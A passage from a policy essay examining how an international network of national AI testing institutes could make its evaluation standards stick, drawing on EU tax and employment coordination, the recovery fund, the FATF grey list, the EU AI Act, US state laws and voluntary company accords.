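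When governments gave up these tax breaks, the Commission could treat some of them as illegal state aid and order governments to recover the money from the companies. In 2001 it opened a series of state aid investigations into such schemes. The ministers had also agreed on the code as part of a wider tax deal, so some governments gave up a scheme in return for something else. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but shared criticism was clearly not the only pressure.

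The EU's code of conduct on business taxation did not end tax competition, because it covered special schemes but not general tax rates, which governments continued to cut. AI safety institutes that agree on one part of a test could similarly become more lenient on another.

The Network cannot easily copy this arrangement because no authority can legislate for all ten members. A national law can put pressure on developers in that country's market, but it gives a foreign institute no reason to keep its thresholds strict.

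### A permanent secretariat

The presidency of the EU's Council passes to a different country every six months. Commission officials drafted the employment guidelines, organised the peer reviews and maintained the indicators whichever country held the presidency, so a government with little interest in social policy could not end the process by neglecting it during its term.

Having a permanent Commission with staff and money did not guarantee that anyone used the results of the social peer reviews, and the Commission hardly followed them up. A secretariat is probably most useful for agreements like the first two, where members want a common standard and someone has to maintain it. In the third situation, it can notice breaches sooner, but only if members let it look for them.

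The Network has no independent secretariat. The United States led it at first, and when the role passed to Britain, the UK government announced neither a term of office nor a rule for choosing a successor, so it is too early to call the leadership a regular rotation. The Network has produced documents under this arrangement, so in that sense it has worked so far. But the British institute has its own software to promote and relations with developers to protect, and the UK government could lose interest.

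### Paying governments to reform

In 2021 the EU began to tie money to reform, which the open method had never done. The Recovery and Resilience Facility, created in response to the pandemic, offered member states up to €724 billion in grants and loans. To get a share, a government had to submit a plan that addressed all or a significant part of the EU's recommendations to it. The plan listed milestones, such as a new law coming into force, and numerical targets. The Commission paid in instalments as the government met them, and could hold back part of a payment if the government fell short.

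The EU had urged Spain for years to use fewer temporary contracts, and Spain's plan for the EU recovery fund included a labour reform due by the end of 2021. The government passed it just in time. The share of employees on temporary contracts fell from about a quarter in 2021 to about 17% in 2023. But the governing coalition had wanted to change labour law before the fund existed, so the money may have affected the deadline and the details more than the decision. Part of the fall reflects a shift to permanent seasonal contracts, under which people can still spend months without work.

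The overall effect is harder to measure. In its 2024 mid-term evaluation of the fund, the Commission reported that governments had made at least "some progress" on 69% of recent recommendations in 2023, up from 52% in 2021. But progress on any set of recommendations tends to build up over time, and before the fund existed, the Commission had already counted at least some progress on about two-thirds of recommendations over several years. The money may have led governments to act sooner without leading many more of them to act.

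Governments may also be paid for reforms that don't work, because the fund can pay them once a law is in force, before anyone knows its effects. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2023 that the fund's monitoring system tracked progress in implementation but was not sufficient to measure performance. It is also too early to know which reforms will survive without further payments, since governments had until the end of August 2026 to meet their last milestones.

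This evidence supports covering the costs that keep poorer institutes from following a common standard. It also suggests that paying a poorer institute to publish a testing policy would teach the richer one less than paying for a complete test, with logs detailed enough for another institute to rerun it.

### When a bad review scares off investors

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Like the EU method, it relies on peer review, and its recommendations are not a treaty. But a country that gets a bad review from the task force can lose a lot of money, unlike a government that gets one under the EU method.

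Experts from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it and assess whether the laws work in practice. The members then discuss the experts' report. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets about a year to correct them. If it does not, the task force can put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The task force puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks its members to take protective measures against them.

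Much of the pressure comes from banks. They treat business with a listed country as riskier, so they make more checks, and some withdraw. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joins the grey list. The figure is uncertain because listed countries often have other problems that put off investors. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) finds that listing made countries more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the standard.

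New laws do not always change what happens in practice, and some countries face more pressure than others. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies for them. Firms in well-known tax havens were more likely to ask for proper identification than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Small countries that depend on foreign banks have much more reason to fear being listed than a country whose own banks dominate world finance.

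A grey list of the Network's members would not work, because banks and investors don't care whether a national institute reports its margins of error. A list of private evaluators could have more effect, because they depend on customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a milder version for Britain, in which AISI would help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. If government buyers in several countries accepted only certified tests, they would give firms a commercial reason to follow the common method, much as banks give countries a reason to follow the task force's standards.

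### Access and American interests

The Network's members have different budgets and host different companies. Besides the British and American budgets, Araujo and colleagues list C$50 million for Canada, €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office, and unclear amounts for Japan and France. These figures are old and cover different periods, but they suggest that a demanding elicitation standard would be much easier for some members to meet than for others.

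Money cannot make up for a lack of models to test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model only to American organisations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute regained access after 17 days.

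The institute that coordinates the Network therefore lost early access to leading models at the request of another member's government. The Network had no rule against such a request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets the reversal as a softer American stance on international safety work. That may be right, but the US government changed its position twice in a few weeks and could do so again.

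According to NIST, the American institute wants to use its work in the Network to advocate US interests, promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims need not prevent agreement. In the second table, each institute prefers its own standard, but both do better by settling on one. The July guidance fits that pattern because it builds on an American draft and the other members accepted it. Self-interest is a bigger problem for thresholds and access, where one country can gain at another's expense.

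New members could change the balance within the Network. Wählisch (2026) reports in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that Germany decided in June to create an institute that would work with international partners on common standards. The government had not yet settled what the institute should do if it discovers a serious risk. Germany is represented in the Network through the EU. If it also joined directly, as France has, European countries would have more influence, but members would have to reconcile one more set of priorities.

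### Two readings of the missing word

The Network's new name, which drops the word "safety", officially reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. In its announcement, the UK government emphasises the science of measurement and presents public trust as a condition for adopting AI.

On the favourable reading, the members chose a name that describes work they can do together. They can agree on how to keep logs or validate a judge model even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A technical name also makes it easier for a government that dislikes talk of AI safety to remain a member. In terms of the payoff tables, the Network has concentrated on agreements that can hold without enforcement.

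On the critical reading, the members gave up the purpose that made the measurements worthwhile. The British institute had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own name in February 2025, and the American one had dropped "safety" from its name that June. The Network's first guidance then left out safeguards, a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results. Members could keep agreeing on better measurements without ever saying which results are cause for concern.

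The guidance fits both readings, because a group that wanted to start with easy topics would have left out much the same things as one that wanted to avoid safety. Individual institutes still study risk, as the British tests of unauthorised attacks and biological tools show. The next few documents should be more informative. The Network expects to turn to agents, and it has said it may cover safeguards, propensities and human uplift later. If its guidance on agents covers only how well they work, and it never takes up the other subjects, the critical reading will look much stronger.

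### China outside the Network

China does not belong to the Network, although Chinese companies make some of the leading models that anyone can download. China's absence matters little for log formats, since Chinese evaluators can read the Network's guidance and use Inspect without joining. It matters much more for thresholds, because if ten members agreed to demand safeguards above a certain score, users could still download a Chinese model that exceeded it.

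Some Chinese researchers want comparable tests too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls on countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led the work with researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge. They found that most of the 24 countries they examined were better prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. The report shows some expert support for common tests, but it does not represent the Chinese government and is not evidence that China would accept the Network's tests.

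Politics is the larger obstacle. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue in July, has a title that gives little reason for optimism. But American and Chinese leaders discussed AI during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, and *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as the start of a dialogue. Chinese membership of the Network seems unlikely while the American institute wants to use it against authoritarian influence. A joint test of one downloadable model would be easier to arrange, because neither side would have to hand anything over.

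### Laws that need tests

Developers have more reason to care about a common testing method if the law requires them to test. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring common tests. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

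The EU's code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound) and external validity (the results hold under real conditions), and to be reproducible (others can repeat the test). The Network wants much the same qualities, so a company or evaluator could use the Network's methods as part of its case for compliance.

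Even here, the law aligns companies' testing methods more than their decisions. The code lets each company define and justify its own risk levels, so two companies could test in the same way, get the same score and still treat it differently.

American states have not gone as far. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, describes two of their laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers a third.

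| Law | What large developers have to do | How far it creates demand for common tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models with standardised methods | Directly |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, including how they use national and international standards, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Indirectly, since each developer chooses its tests |
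| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Indirectly, for the same reason |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | More strongly, since auditors need something to check against |

The Illinois audits could become important for the Network. Without an outside standard, an auditor can check only whether a company followed its own rules. If auditors in Illinois and regulators in Brussels accepted the same method, developers could avoid running two versions of the same test. But none of the three state laws requires auditors or developers to use the Network's guidance.

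The AI Office both belongs to the Network and enforces the AI Act, so it can carry methods from the Network into European regulation. The Act requires it to take international approaches into account when it helps draw up codes of practice. This double role also gives other members a reason to be careful. A recommendation they regard as optional could become the normal way to comply in Europe, so an American official might resist wording that would otherwise seem harmless. A developer might also hesitate to show a weakness to an institute that shares its findings with a regulator. Clear rules on what the Office's testers may pass on to its enforcement staff would help.

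### Promises from companies and governments

Voluntary commitments can also create demand for tests. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

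The accord has become more specific since then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports a meeting between the companies and the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The order is odd, because the auditors will start before the companies have standards for them to audit. It also gives the Network an opportunity, because its guidance is written for outside evaluators.

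The accord may have the prospect of law behind it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation. The Straits Times notes that President Trump's opposition to binding requirements seems to be weakening, and that the task force told developers in October that they must report security incidents. A company that expects a law may prefer to show that its voluntary audits work. It may also try to make the audits as undemanding as possible, hoping that lawmakers will copy them.

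Britain wants a broader agreement between governments. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Andy Burnham calls on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact is planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims.

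The G20 would bring China and India into the discussion and includes all the Network's members except Kenya and Singapore. However, larger groups usually agree on vaguer wording. For example, "independent safety checks" could mean a week of testing by a foreign institute or a questionnaire from a consultant the company chose. If the compact referred to the Network's methods for such checks, it would be much harder to satisfy with a questionnaire.

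### The case for staying voluntary

The Network is still learning how to test, and a law could make its mistakes harder to correct. If governments had made the unreliable judge models of July 2025 compulsory, evaluators would have had to keep using them until legislators changed the rule. Voluntary guidance lets evaluators replace such models immediately.

A voluntary group can also include governments that would never sign a binding agreement. The United States has stayed a member despite a change of government, a change of name and its absence from a joint exercise. A treaty with penalties might well have lost the United States, along with most of the leading developers. The group can still do useful work on log formats and many testing methods, because members benefit from using the same ones.

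Mengesha argues that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitment, and proposes a registry in which developers, governments and others record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. Institutes could do the same for test scores. One might write that it would warn its government if a model found 60% of the errors in laboratory procedures, and another might choose 80%. They would not have to agree, but each would know about the difference before a dangerous model appeared, and it would be harder for either to quietly relax its threshold to please a developer. Mengesha's proposal does not rely entirely on transparency, though, because it would also reward good plans and penalize broken promises.

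### The case for binding rules

Voluntary cooperation is weakest where the stakes are highest, as with access to models and the setting of thresholds. The British institute depends on companies and the American government for access to the best models, which it needs to test them before release. Each country also has a reason to set more lenient thresholds than the others. Better guidance would not change the incentives in either case.

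Binding rules need not name a benchmark or a prompt. A law could require developers to give qualified evaluators access before release, and require evaluators to publish their settings, sample sizes and margins of error. The Network could still decide how to run the tests and revise its advice as often as necessary. Such a law would also make window-dressing less appealing, since an evaluator who claimed to follow the common method would have to publish enough detail for others to check the claim.

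EU governments withdrew harmful tax schemes when the Commission could also take legal action against some of them, and some evidence suggests that governments reformed faster when they were paid to. The Financial Action Task Force shows that formally voluntary standards can have force if banks or buyers act on them. But the most powerful countries feel the least pressure from its standards, and the institutes would have the same problem with the United States.

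National laws would not have prevented the dispute in September. The companies were willing to share their models with Britain, but their own government asked them to wait. If a British law had required access, one government would have been demanding the models while the other asked the companies to withhold them. To resolve that conflict, the two governments would need a binding agreement with each other.
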